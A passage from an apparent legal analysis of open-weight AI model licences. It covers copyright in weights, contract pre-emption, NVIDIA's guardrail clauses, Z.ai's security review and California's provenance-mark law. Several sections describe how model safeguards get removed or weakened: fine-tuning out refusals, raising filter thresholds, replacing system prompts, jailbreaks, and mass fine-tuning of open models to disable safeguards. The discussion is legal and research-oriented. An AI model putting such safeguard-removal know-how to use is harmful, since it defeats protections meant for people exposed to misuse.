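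Meta and Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, require a click on their official download pages, so they have a good argument that those users agreed to the terms. But they do not control every route to the models, and Henderson and Lemley found that even Stability AI's own demonstration of a Stable Diffusion model on Hugging Face did not link to any terms.

### A copy from a third party

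A use restriction is hardest for a developer to enforce against someone who never visited its page. If a person fine-tunes Llama 4 and uploads the result without Meta's licence, an engineer who downloads it and builds a product has not agreed to anything with Meta.

Contracts bind only the parties to them. The stranger may have broken a promise to pass on Meta's terms. Meta could sue, but the stranger may be anonymous or have no money. Meta could also have a claim against Priya if she had knowingly helped the stranger break the agreement. But if she only found the file, Henderson and Lemley see no contract to enforce against her. Courts have occasionally enforced restrictions on a physical object or a piece of software against later owners, but they generally dislike such restrictions, and here the developer may own nothing that a restriction could attach to.

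Priya's position would be different if copyright protected the weights. Infringement does not require knowledge, so she would need permission to copy the model, and the stranger could not give her more permission than Meta allowed. She would have to rely on Meta's licence, including its restrictions, to defend herself. Her ignorance might reduce the damages, but it would not make the copying lawful.

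| How the person got the weights | If copyright protects them | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked to accept on the developer's page | Needs the licence and has also agreed to a contract | Contract only, subject to pre-emption |
| Downloaded them from a page that merely links to a policy | Needs the licence; the policy applies if the licence incorporates it | Probably no contract without clear notice |
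| Got them from a third party and never saw terms | Needs the licence, even if unaware of it | No contract with the developer |

Developers cannot easily fix this with better drafting. They could require everyone to click to accept the license before downloading, but the point of an open-weight release is that people can share the model, and a single copy passed on without that step can supply everyone else.

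### When copyright law overrides a contract

A user who clicked to accept the agreement can still argue that federal copyright law pre-empts, or overrides, it. Contract law in the United States is state law, while Congress decides what copyright protects and what people may freely copy. If a company could forbid copying of unprotected material through standard terms that everyone must accept, it would gain by contract a right that Congress had refused to grant. Henderson and Lemley base much of their case against AI licence terms on this problem.

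Section 301(a) of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are "equivalent" to the exclusive rights of copyright, such as reproduction and adaptation, in the kinds of material copyright deals with. It applies even when the particular material does not qualify for copyright protection. Courts have applied it to facts in a database, for example, because Congress meant facts to be free to use. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning covers weights and outputs that lack a human author, though they know of no court that has ruled on a work made by a machine.

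The Eleventh Circuit's decision in *Dunlap v. G&L* (2004) could help developers. The court reasoned that ideas fall outside copyright's subject matter altogether, so the Copyright Act does not displace state-law claims over them. A developer could make the same argument about weights if a court found them to be an unprotectable method of operation. Henderson and Lemley consider the decision plainly wrong and hope other courts will ignore it.

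If the section applies to the material, most courts ask whether the state claim requires an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. They disagree about whether a promise qualifies as that element.

The main authority for developers is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had spent over $10 million compiling telephone listings. It sold them on disk to consumers at a low price, under a licence that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the disks and resold the listings online. The Seventh Circuit assumed that copyright did not protect the listings and enforced the licence anyway. It reasoned that the two rights are not equivalent, because a copyright restricts everyone while a contract restricts only those who agree to it. The court said the licence would not bind someone who found a copy of the disk in the street. This reasoning strongly supports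 a developer whose user clicked "accept", but it seriously weakens a claim against Priya.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a narrower view of contracts in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of showing its transcriptions in search results, and sued for breach of the site's terms because it did not own the copyright in the songs. The court held that the Copyright Act pre-empted the contract claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction and derivative use, which copyright already governs. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2023.

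Henderson and Lemley place the Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth, among the courts that reject *ProCD*. They cite a 2017 survey by the legal scholar Guy Rub that counted the Ninth among the courts that accept it, along with the Fifth, Seventh, Eleventh and Federal Circuits. The uncertainty is awkward for AI companies, many of which are based in the Ninth Circuit.

A second form of pre-emption applies when a state-law claim obstructs the purposes of federal law, even if the claim is not equivalent to copyright. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup used it to reject contract claims by the social media company X against a business that collected and sold public posts. X did not own the posts and had only a non-exclusive licence from its users, so it had no right to exclude others. Its terms would also have removed the defence of fair use and taken unprotected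 material, such as user names, out of the public domain. The judge distinguished these mass terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. Other judges need not follow a trial court's decision, but Henderson and Lemley note that *ProCD* never addressed this form of pre-emption. A court that follows *ProCD* could therefore still adopt Alsup's reasoning.

Claims outside contract law do not seem to be an adequate substitute. Pre-emption also bars many claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that misusing information one may lawfully access does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, so the Act can no longer be used to enforce ordinary website terms.

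### Terms against competition and terms against harm

Henderson and Lemley expect terms against competition to be the hardest to enforce. In the earlier example, a company had Llama 2 write 10,000 practice questions and trained its own chatbot on them. Meta would complain that the company copied the outputs and made something new from them. Genius made a similar complaint about material it didn't own, and Meta doesn't own the outputs either. The ban would also stop rivals from relying on fair use, the defence that AI companies use when authors and publishers sue them for training on their works.

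Competition law is a further obstacle. A company can normally refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it deals only with those who promise not to compete. California has a statute against non-compete agreements, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that a restraint between businesses is void only if it is unreasonable.

Owning copyright in the weights would not necessarily make a use restriction enforceable. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company's licence forbade customers to develop competing products for 99 years. The court held that this was copyright misuse and refused to enforce the company's copyright. The same doctrine may apply to a model developer. If the weights are not protected by copyright, the restriction may be pre-empted instead.

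Terms that prohibit harmful uses are more likely to survive pre-emption. A ban on impersonating real people protects privacy and reputation, and a ban on writing malicious code protects public safety. Courts could treat either purpose as the extra element that distinguishes the claim from a copyright claim. Henderson and Lemley compare *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), in which surfers sued a clothing company for putting their photograph in its catalogue. Their claims survived because the company had used their names and image to sell shirts, not just republished a picture. Judge Alsup also said that state privacy laws should escape pre-emption.

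Calling a term "responsible use" does not make it safe, however. Midjourney, an image generator, once threatened to recover its costs from users who infringed other people's intellectual property. Henderson and Lemley think a contract claim on that basis would come very close to the ones that failed in *Genius* and *X Corp.*

Non-commercial terms fall somewhere between promises to pay and promises not to copy. They resemble a demand that businesses pay, and many courts enforce promises to pay even when they would find a promise not to copy pre-empted. *ProCD* itself concerned a ban on commercial use. But a developer that wants payment can charge for the model, whereas a ban excludes commercial users at any price. By the same reasoning, a revenue threshold like Moonshot's is probably less vulnerable to pre-emption than Llama 2's ban on training other models, since a large host can keep using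 the model if it reaches a deal.

The distinction between terms against competition and terms against harm is partly a prediction about what judges will find sympathetic. Henderson and Lemley say that policy will, and should, affect the result. The test under section 301(a) is only whether a right is equivalent to copyright, not whether it is good for society. On that test, terms against harm still have a fairly strong case, because copyright does not give an owner general control over what people use a copy for. It is harder to predict how courts will answer the broader question of what Congress intended.

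### Known users and foreign courts

The objections based on assent and third parties matter much less when the developer knows who its user is. Meta, for example, collects the details of people who download Llama 4 from its own page. A cloud company that negotiates an agreement with Moonshot has plainly accepted its terms, and Judge Alsup's reasoning about mass terms would hardly apply. Henderson and Lemley accept that a court might well enforce some terms against a user who actually agreed to them, especially in the Seventh Circuit.

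Pre-emption of this kind is also specific to US law. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, came close to the opposite rule in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015). PR Aviation took flight data from Ryanair's website for a price comparison service, after ticking a box to accept terms that forbade this. The EU's database directive gives lawful users of a protected database certain freedoms that a contract cannot remove. The court held that those freedoms do not apply to a database protected by neither copyright nor the database right, so the directive did not stop Ryanair from restricting the use of its data by contract. If weights have no protection in the EU, a developer may therefore have more freedom to restrict their use by contract than if they were protected databases.

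National contract law still applies, and German courts will not enforce standard terms that are surprising or that unreasonably disadvantage the other side, even between businesses. Foreign law also does not generally bind someone to a contract they are not a party to. Suing in a European court may not avoid the American rules, since the Llama licences select California law and California courts.

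Companies may also obey terms that a court would not enforce. A large business that expects to win may still want to avoid years of litigation, and its customers, insurers or a future buyer may ask whether it has complied with its licences. Henderson and Lemley cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel bound by contracts even when the law would not enforce them. A licence can therefore influence cautious organisations, but it has hardly any effect on someone who already plans to commit fraud.

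### Remedies and the record so far

A developer that wins a contract case normally gets compensation for its own loss. If a large host uses Kimi K3 without an agreement, Moonshot can point to the fee it would have charged. If a fraudster uses a model to deceive pensioners, the pensioners lose the money. The developer may suffer some damage to its reputation, but that is hard to prove or value. A court could order the fraudster to stop using the model, but only after the developer had identified him.

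Copyright remedies are better in theory. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proof of loss, but only if the owner registered the work in time. The Copyright Office might refuse to register weights. Injunctions are not automatic either. After Jacobsen won his appeal, the trial judge again refused him a preliminary injunction because he had not presented enough evidence of likely harm. The parties settled in 2010.

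A developer can use copyright to have its model weights taken down without going to court, but only until someone contests the takedown, as Meta's 2023 campaign over the first Llama model shows. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner sends a notice to the site that hosts a file, and the site removes the file to protect itself from liability. The person who posted the file can send a counter-notice, and the site then normally restores it within 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. The developer must therefore either prove its copyright or let the file return. Recipients of the Llama weights contested Meta's notices, and Meta gave up the campaign.

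By 2025, model developers had suspended accounts on their own services and some had threatened to enforce their terms of use, but Henderson and Lemley knew of none that had gone to court for damages or an injunction over those terms. Yet people had widely used open image models to make sexual images of real people without consent, which those models' licences generally forbid. In 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued websites offering such images, relying on public law rather than on any model's licence.

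Developers must have had reasons besides cost for not suing, since some of them are among the richest companies in the world. A developer that sues risks a ruling that its weights are unprotected or that federal law pre-empts its terms, which would weaken every licence it has issued. Winning could also hurt the developer, because AI companies collect training data from websites whose terms often forbid it, and a strong precedent for enforcing such terms would help those websites sue them. Companies that sell access to their own data, such as social media platforms, have more to gain from strict enforcement.

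### Cursor, Rakuten and the effect of publicity

Two disputes in March 2026 were about credit for the underlying model rather than harmful use. In each, outsiders found out within about a day which model the company had built on.

The coding tool Cursor launched a model called Composer 2, describing it as "frontier-level coding intelligence". According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, the announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer known as Fynn identified the base model within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program on his own computer and reading the model's identifier in a request, and Cursor then confirmed it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a vice president, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter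 of the computing power behind the final one.

That proportion does not matter, because the licence also covers derivative works. Kimi K2.5's modified MIT licence has a display rule like K3's. The K2.5 rule applies above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, an article on a legal information site, says Cursor probably exceeded both figures. A programming tool seems unlikely to have that many users, but exceeding either figure is enough for the rule to apply.

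In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". A separate agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, so Cursor may never have been in breach. In response to the publicity, Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and said that future announcements would be clearer about where a model came from, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Recording Law reported no known lawsuit as of that month.

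The Japanese company Rakuten seems to have had less of an excuse. Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March under Apache 2.0, as part of a programme that the Japanese government promotes, and called it the country's largest high-performance AI model. The model card credits "the best from the open-source community". According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology blog, readers found the entry "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file in less than a day. KOCPC and Recording Law both report that Rakuten had deleted DeepSeek's MIT licence file, and KOCPC adds that the company put in a NOTICE file. Neither is a strong source for the deletion, but anyone can easily check the configuration entry.

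If the reports are right, Rakuten broke the main duty in the MIT licence, which is to keep the copyright notice and licence text with every copy. The court in *Jacobsen* treated this kind of term as a condition. The duty directly concerns copying and distribution, so DeepSeek would have a strong claim if copyright protected the weights. If it did not, DeepSeek would have to rely on its copyright in any code Rakuten copied, or prove a contract with a company that may never have clicked to accept the licence. Japanese copyright law does not clearly protect the weights, because it covers only creative expressions of thoughts or feelings.

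In both cases, outsiders publicly identified the original model faster than a lawsuit could have, regardless of who owned the weights. Publicity worked because the companies cared about their reputations and had left an identifier where outsiders could read it. People who use a model for fraud on their own hardware leave no such trace. Even when outsiders allege a forbidden use, as they did with the Chinese military and Llama, the user still has the weights.

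## Licence terms that keep safety layers in place

A guardrail clause penalises anyone who removes or weakens a model's safety layer, whatever they want the model for. It differs from a use restriction, which forbids using the model for a particular purpose, such as running a power grid. A novelist who switches off a filter to write a murder scene would break a guardrail clause, but a fraudster who leaves every filter running would not.

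Developers may find a guardrail clause easier to enforce through copyright than a use restriction. Running a power grid involves none of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, so under *MDY v. Blizzard* a ban on using the model for it is probably only a contractual promise. Adapting a work is one of those rights, and deleting a filter from the code or training the refusals out of the weights adapts part of the release. The argument is strongest for filters written as ordinary code, which copyright probably protects, and much weaker for refusals trained into the weights. It doesn't cover a user who gets round a refusal with a clever prompt, because that changes nothing in the files.

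### NVIDIA's clause from 2024 to 2026

NVIDIA's Open Model License of 14 June 2024 had no guardrail clause. By 28 April 2025, NVIDIA had added one that ended a user's rights automatically, with no warning required, if they bypassed, disabled, circumvented or reduced the effectiveness of a safety guardrail contained in the model. The clause also covered the guardrail's settings, along with technical limitations, encryption, security, digital rights management and authentication. It made no exception for a user who replaced the guardrail with something better.

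In the version of 24 October 2025, NVIDIA kept the list but ended the licence only if the user acted "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". Its successor, the Open Model Agreement, released on 2 April 2026, has no guardrail clause (NVIDIA, 2026).

| Version | Guardrail clause | Ethics terms | What ends the licence automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2024 | None | Encouragement to take care; ban on illegal uses | Certain infringement suits |
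| 28 April 2025 | Absolute | Use must fit NVIDIA's Trustworthy AI terms, on a separate web page | Certain infringement suits; weakening a guardrail |
| 24 October 2025 | Allows a similar guardrail instead | Same as April 2025 | Certain infringement suits; weakening a guardrail without a similar one |
| 2 April 2026 | None | None | Certain infringement suits |

The 2026 agreement calls its licence "irrevocable", although a user who sues over patents or copyright can still lose it. NVIDIA left the guardrail clause out of a separate licence for its Nemotron language models and has also adopted OpenMDW, the permissive licence written for models. It applies the 2026 agreement to other developers' work as well. The catalogue page for NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a copy of a Chinese model, lists the agreement as the governing download terms and the MIT licence only as additional information.

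The old guardrail clause still applies to some models, however, because the 2026 agreement covers only works that carry a notice placing them under it. A model that NVIDIA released under the October 2025 text keeps that text's clause until NVIDIA relicenses the model. Someone who downloaded a model in May 2025 may still be bound by the absolute version, because the licence allows updates only to comply with legal and regulatory requirements. The simplest fix would be to download the model again from a page that offers the newer terms.

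### What a model "contains"

NVIDIA's clause protects only guardrails "contained in the Model". The licence defines the model broadly, as the weights and other parameters plus the software, algorithms, configuration files and documentation that NVIDIA shares under the agreement.

A filter in the inference code is therefore part of the model, and so is the score at which the filter blocks a request. A user who raises that score from 0.5 to 0.9 has weakened the guardrail without deleting anything. A configuration file can also contain a default system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the software places before each conversation. If NVIDIA's default prompt includes an instruction to refuse dangerous requests, a business that replaces the prompt with its own, as businesses routinely do, may have disabled a guardrail.

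A licence clause about "safety guardrails" probably covers refusals trained into the weights, though this is less clear than it is for encryption or a login check. Refusal training is one of the most common safety measures in a language model, and a clause that left it out would protect very little. A user could still argue that a tendency spread over billions of numbers is not a guardrail in the same sense, because it is not a separate mechanism that someone can switch off.

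Whether the clause covers a guard model depends on how NVIDIA distributes it. If NVIDIA ships it in the same release as the main model, the main model arguably "contains" it. If users have to download it from another page, it probably falls outside the clause, even when the model card recommends it. The card is documentation and therefore part of the model, but it contains only a recommendation to run the filter.

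The clause is hardest to apply to filtered training data. Suppose a developer removed virology papers from the training data and a university laboratory fine-tunes the model on a collection of them. The laboratory has undone a safety measure, but the model files contained nothing for it to remove. To apply the clause, NVIDIA would have to call the missing knowledge a "technical limitation". Taken literally, that phrase would also cover the maximum length of an input, so a court would probably read it more narrowly, to mean something like the security measures listed with it.

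NVIDIA's guardrail clause also does less than Google's terms for the older Gemma models to bind people who receive modified versions. Someone who modifies an NVIDIA model may publish the result under different terms, and the licence does not expressly require those terms to repeat the clause. If one user trains the refusals out and a second user downloads the result, the first loses its licence for bypassing the guardrail, which the second has not done.

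### How well safeguards survive changes to the weights

Guardrail clauses are based on the assumption that a safeguard stays in place unless somebody decides to remove it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that undermines this assumption by showing that safeguards inside the weights can fail after fine-tuning on harmless material, even when the people doing it have no interest in removing them.

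A user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. According to Casper and colleagues, tamper-resistant training can at most make this burdensome. They also report that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

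Data filtering lasts longer, but unevenly. It seems to limit a model durably when the developer removes material on an entire field of science or engineering. It does not do so for narrow scientific topics or for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. The details of the filtering also matter, since it was ineffective in one test on gpt-oss. Nobody yet knows how well filtering can limit hacking ability, because attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge.

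A guardrail clause therefore protects mostly the wrong things. In a language model, it most plausibly covers refusals, which are among the least durable safeguards. Data filtering is more durable in some fields, but the clause may not cover it and is less needed there. Anyone who wants a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already altered. The clause influences only users who read licences and try to comply, and some of them will weaken a safeguard without noticing.

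### A firm that weakens refusals by accident

Harrow Lane, an invented insurer, fine-tunes an NVIDIA model on 8,000 of its old customer letters so that the model will write in the company's style. None of the letters is harmful, but the fine-tuning reduces the number of dangerous test requests the model would refuse from 96 out of 100 to 81. The company never runs such a test because it only wants the model to write letters about burst pipes.

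Read literally, the April 2025 clause ends Harrow Lane's licence on the day the company finishes training, because it has reduced the efficacy of a guardrail. This applies whether or not the company meant to do so. Harrow Lane gets no notice and no time to repair the damage, and it goes on using the model unaware that anything has happened.

Harrow Lane would have a fairly good defence. "Bypass", "disable" and "circumvent" all describe things people do on purpose, and a court might read "reduce the efficacy of" in the same way. The licence also allows users to create derivative models. NVIDIA is very unlikely to have meant ordinary fine-tuning to end the licence, since that is the usual way to create one. A weakness in this defence is that NVIDIA could have included the word "intentionally" but didn't.

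Under the October 2025 text, the company can keep its rights by adding a "substantially similar" guardrail. A guard model that screens requests works differently from a trained refusal, so "similar" presumably refers to what the two achieve. The words "appropriate for your use case" support that reading. They also suggest that an employee-only tool that just writes insurance letters needs less protection than a public chatbot.

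But the clause sets no measure of efficacy. A fall from 96 refusals to 95 is also a reduction, and the licence doesn't define when a reduction is too small to matter. If Harrow Lane deploys the model in March, discovers the weakness in May and adds a guard model in June, its rights may have ended in March, and the licence has no procedure for restoring them. A careful company would run the same tests before and after fine-tuning, keep the results, and install the guard model before launch. That is good practice anyway, and encouraging it may be the clause's most useful effect. The exception gives little protection to testers who disable a guardrail to see what the model does without one.

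### A licence that names the filter

NVIDIA took another approach with Sana, a model that generates images. The licence file stored with the weights in January 2025 defines the "Safe Model" as ShieldGemma-2B, a guard model from Google that covers sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. Users have to obtain ShieldGemma separately from Google and pass all input through it.

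Besides requiring filtering, Sana's licence forbids users to process or generate "Not Safe For Work" content, which it defines as potentially disturbing material, "including but not limited to" four kinds that roughly match ShieldGemma's categories. Users are solely responsible for any harm that results from inadequate filtering. They may use Sana only for research or evaluation, and only on NVIDIA processors. Breaking any term ends the licence immediately.

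Naming the filter makes the duty easy to understand and fairly easy to check, since a user either ran ShieldGemma-2B or did not. But it also ties users to one product from 2024. Someone who runs a newer, better filter instead breaks the licence, whereas NVIDIA's later "substantially similar" wording would have allowed the change. Users must also accept Google's terms for ShieldGemma, and if Google took the model down, new users of Sana could not comply with the licence.

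The filter also doesn't match the ban very well. ShieldGemma-2B takes only text, so it can check the prompt but not the resulting image. An innocent prompt can still produce a disturbing image, and a painting of a battlefield might count as "potentially disturbing" without falling into any of the four categories. The licence also sets no score at which ShieldGemma must block a prompt. A user could run the filter on every prompt, block those it flags, and still produce images that breach the ban.

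These terms have no expiry date, and the licence has no clause that lets NVIDIA amend it, so they still apply to anyone who took the weights under that file. The Open Model Agreement of 2026 did not replace them, for the same reason that it did not replace the October 2025 licence. NVIDIA would have to offer the Sana weights again under other terms.

### A security review for the largest hosts

The GLM-5.3 licence from Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, requires some companies to pass Z.ai's security review before they use the model, or anything derived from it, for any commercial purpose. It doesn't specify a required component or a forbidden purpose. The review clause, which Brand and Lambert quote in full, applies to a licensee that runs a Model-as-a-Service business and whose group has revenue above $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. Z.ai "reasonably" determines the scope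 and method of the review.

The Italian technology company noze read the file on 2 September 2026 and reports in its article *GLM-5.3* that the rest of it follows the MIT licence almost word for word. The definition of Model-as-a-Service, including its two exclusions, closely resembles the one in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.

The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is under the plain MIT licence, which has no review clause. The Hugging Face record for the larger model, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists a custom licence named "glm-5.3" and shows that anyone can download the files without requesting access.

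On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, 2026). In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working attacks, while its predecessor scored 24.4%.

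The company published the weights on 25 August, three days early. Axios notes that the company conceded it could not control how people changed or used the model after that. Other developers posted compressed copies almost immediately, and one set had 74,544 downloads by 2 September, according to noze.

If the clause is meant for safety, the review gives Z.ai back a little of that control where it might do the most good. A large cloud company can offer GLM-5.3 to millions of customers, and unlike Z.ai it can watch for attacks and close accounts, so a review could check that it does. The clause also requires no payment, which is hard to explain if Z.ai only wanted a share of the income. Z.ai took a similar approach in November with the next model, GLM-5.4. Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), a brief Chinese news item on the launch, reports that the API would open after a safety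 assessment and that the company planned to release the weights "responsibly".

The weak point in this account is the threshold, which limits the clause to a handful of the world's largest companies. They probably have the best security of anyone who will host the model. A model is no less dangerous on the servers of a company with $50 million in revenue, and a small host is more likely to lack a security team. Someone planning an attack can run the weights privately without a review.

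The review also gives Z.ai a say over the companies that could take the most business from it. Huxiu reports that Z.ai raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026 while usage grew by 400%, so it has a valuable service to protect. The licence sets no deadline for a decision and no criteria for passing, and Z.ai might ask to see much of a rival's infrastructure. An American cloud company may be unwilling to open its systems to a Chinese developer on any terms, in which case the clause works as a ban. Brand and Lambert also point out that the licence does not define "affiliates", which leaves doubt about who has to be counted, although the Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law defines.

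noze describes the review as a discretionary authorisation, which is a little too strong given the word "reasonably". If Z.ai refused a company for no good reason, the company could object that Z.ai had broken its own licence. But it would have to argue this before it had any right to use the model commercially, and few companies would build a product on that basis.

A commercial motive better explains the $10 billion threshold, while a safety motive explains why Z.ai asked for a review instead of a fee. Z.ai may well have had both. But if misuse was the main concern, reviewing every host, or every host without adequate monitoring, would have been a more natural rule. The clause should be easier to enforce than most terms in this field, because Z.ai can easily find the companies it covers and those companies could hardly claim not to know about it.

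### Provenance marks under California law

NVIDIA and Z.ai chose to include their clauses, but the California AI Transparency Act requires some developers to include one. The Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that has more than a million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in California. It covers images, video and audio but not text, so it does not affect most of the models discussed so far.

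A developer covered by the Act must put a hidden mark, which the Act calls a latent disclosure, in the content its system creates. As far as is feasible and reasonable, the mark has to convey the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The developer must also offer a free tool that detects the mark.

Section 22757.3(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code extends this duty to licensees. A developer that licenses its system must contractually require the licensee to preserve the system's ability to add the mark. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Developers face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a licensee keeps using the system after revocation, public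 lawyers can seek a court order against it and recovery of their legal costs.

The Act was due to apply from 1 January 2026, but an amendment signed in October 2025, AB 853, moved the date to 2 August 2026. The amendment also added duties, starting on 1 January 2027, for large online platforms and for websites that host models for download.

These rules suit a developer that licenses its system to 20 business customers under negotiated contracts, but they are very hard to combine with a permissive licence. Suppose a company runs an image generator with three million monthly users and also posts the weights and inference code under Apache 2.0. The code adds the mark in a separate step at the end. If the company learns on Monday morning that a design studio has deleted that step, the Act gives it until Friday morning to revoke the studio's licence.

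The company cannot revoke the studio's licence under Apache 2.0. The copyright licence is expressly irrevocable, and the studio has broken no term, because Apache 2.0 permits modification and does not require anyone to keep a particular function. The company had arguably breached the Act before the studio did anything, because it licensed its system without the contract term the Act requires. The MIT licence and NVIDIA's 2026 agreement also lack such a term, and the NVIDIA licence is irrevocable except after certain lawsuits. NVIDIA's 2025 clauses came closer to what California requires, because they automatically ended the licence when someone disabled a protected mechanism, which might have included a watermark.

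The company could add a marking clause to Apache 2.0, but the result would no longer be an open-source licence. The Open Source Initiative's AI definition protects the freedom to change a system's output, and deleting the mark changes the output. A separate contract that users must click to accept would restrict the same freedom, and would not bind people who got the weights from someone else.

The company might instead argue that the Act does not apply to the files it posted. Its three million users visit an online system with an interface, filters and servers, and the weights are only one part of it. The company cannot count the people who run the weights at home. This argument is credible but risky, because the Act is meant to keep marks on synthetic media. A judge may be reluctant to let a developer avoid it by publishing the most important part of the system with a marking step that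 is easy to remove.

Training the mark into the weights would make it harder to lose, but the contract term would still be missing. It would also remain unclear what happens when an ordinary user, like Harrow Lane with its letters, fine-tunes the model for another purpose and accidentally damages the mark. The duty to revoke depends on what the developer knows and whether the system can still add the mark, with no exception for honest mistakes.

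If copyright does not protect weights, revoking a licence to them may achieve nothing. The Act solves this problem by requiring licensees to stop using the system after revocation, so a court could order them to stop without deciding who owns the weights. But the developer can only revoke the licences of people it can identify, and it will not know most of the people who have its files.

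## Effects on auditing and independent safety research

A researcher who wants to know whether an open-weight model is safe has to run it, examine its internal calculations, and change it to see what a hostile user could turn it into. She also needs to test it with its safety layer switched off, because a layer that usually works can hide what the model underneath can do. If she builds monitors, such as guard models, she may want to train them on the model's outputs. She then publishes her results, and often someone pays her for the work. A developer that writes licence terms to stop fraudsters or rivals may forbid some of these acts without having thought about safety researchers.

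### What four kinds of licence allow

The table compares how four licences, one of each kind, treat these acts. The MIT licence is the permissive example, and Meta's Llama 4 licence of April 2025, together with its acceptable use policy, is the custom licence with a list of forbidden uses. The undated Research License from the French developer Mistral AI excludes commercial use. The last column uses the October 2025 version of NVIDIA's Open Model License, which has a guardrail clause.

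| Act | Permissive (MIT) | Llama-type (Llama 4) | Non-commercial (Mistral AI) | Guardrail clause (NVIDIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Allowed: "use" | Allowed: "use" | Allowed for "Research Purposes" | Allowed: "use" |
| Inspecting its internals | Allowed: "without restriction" | Allowed: "use" | Allowed for "Research Purposes" | Allowed: "use" |
| Changing it | Allowed: "modify" | Allowed: "make modifications" | Allowed for research: "create Derivatives" | Unclear: "create derivative works", but not "reduce the efficacy of" a guardrail |
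| Testing it with a safety layer disabled | Allowed: "without restriction" | Forbidden: "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures" | Allowed for research: no term against it | Forbidden "without a substantially similar Guardrail" |
| Training monitors on its outputs | Allowed: no term on outputs | Allowed, with "Llama" at the start of the monitor's name if distributed | Allowed for "Research Purposes" | Allowed: "claims no ownership rights in outputs" |
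| Publishing results | Allowed: no term against it | Allowed: no term against it | Allowed for "scientific or academic research"; unclear for a company | Allowed: no term against it |
| Being paid | Allowed: "sell" | Allowed: no general ban on commercial use | Forbidden if "intended to generate revenue" | Allowed: "commercially usable" |

The Llama 4 policy bans removing safety measures and has no exception for research. The ban appears under the heading "Violate the law or others' rights", so a researcher could argue that it covers only removals that break a law or harm somebody, but the item itself has no such limit. The policy also forbids generating malicious code, so someone who tests whether Llama 4 will write a virus breaks the policy if the model writes one.

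Meta nevertheless asks users to report "risky content generated by the model". A tester could cite this as a sign that Meta expects people to look for such content. But anyone who reports a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) also admits to circumventing a safety measure.

NVIDIA's clause has a similar effect on ordinary red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged but arguably still bypasses a guardrail. A laboratory might reply that a locked computer with no outside users is a guardrail "appropriate for your use case", but it would be hard to show that this is "substantially similar" to a trained refusal.

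### A university, an audit firm and a start-up

The MIT licence allows a university laboratory with a public grant to train the refusals out of a model, measure what the model can then do, and publish the method. Mistral's licence, the strictest of the four towards businesses, also allows this, but the research must not be "directly or indirectly connected to any commercial activities". If a software company paid for part of the project, it would be unclear whether Mistral's licence still allowed it.

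With Llama 4, the laboratory would have to send Meta "a detailed request" for permission. A laboratory in Munich would have a further problem, because the policy's EU exclusion covers individuals as well as companies. The exclusion would therefore apply to researchers at a public university even if the university itself is not a "company".

If the laboratory breaks Meta's or NVIDIA's terms, it may lose its licence. Assuming it needs the licence at all, it then could not lawfully repeat the experiment if a reviewer asked for another test.

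A hospital might pay a firm to audit a model before buying a product built on it. The firm may charge for auditing Llama 4 or an NVIDIA model, but it faces the same limits on disabling safeguards as the university. Mistral's licence prohibits the audit because it excludes "any testing or proof-of-concept" meant to generate revenue. An unpaid audit by the firm would also be prohibited, because the licence excludes the daily tasks of people employed by companies.

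The firm might have trouble publishing transcripts too. Under Mistral's licence, a commercial entity's distribution of outputs does not count as research, even if it is free of charge. But the licence defines distribution as supplying copies of the model or its derivatives, a definition that would not cover transcripts.

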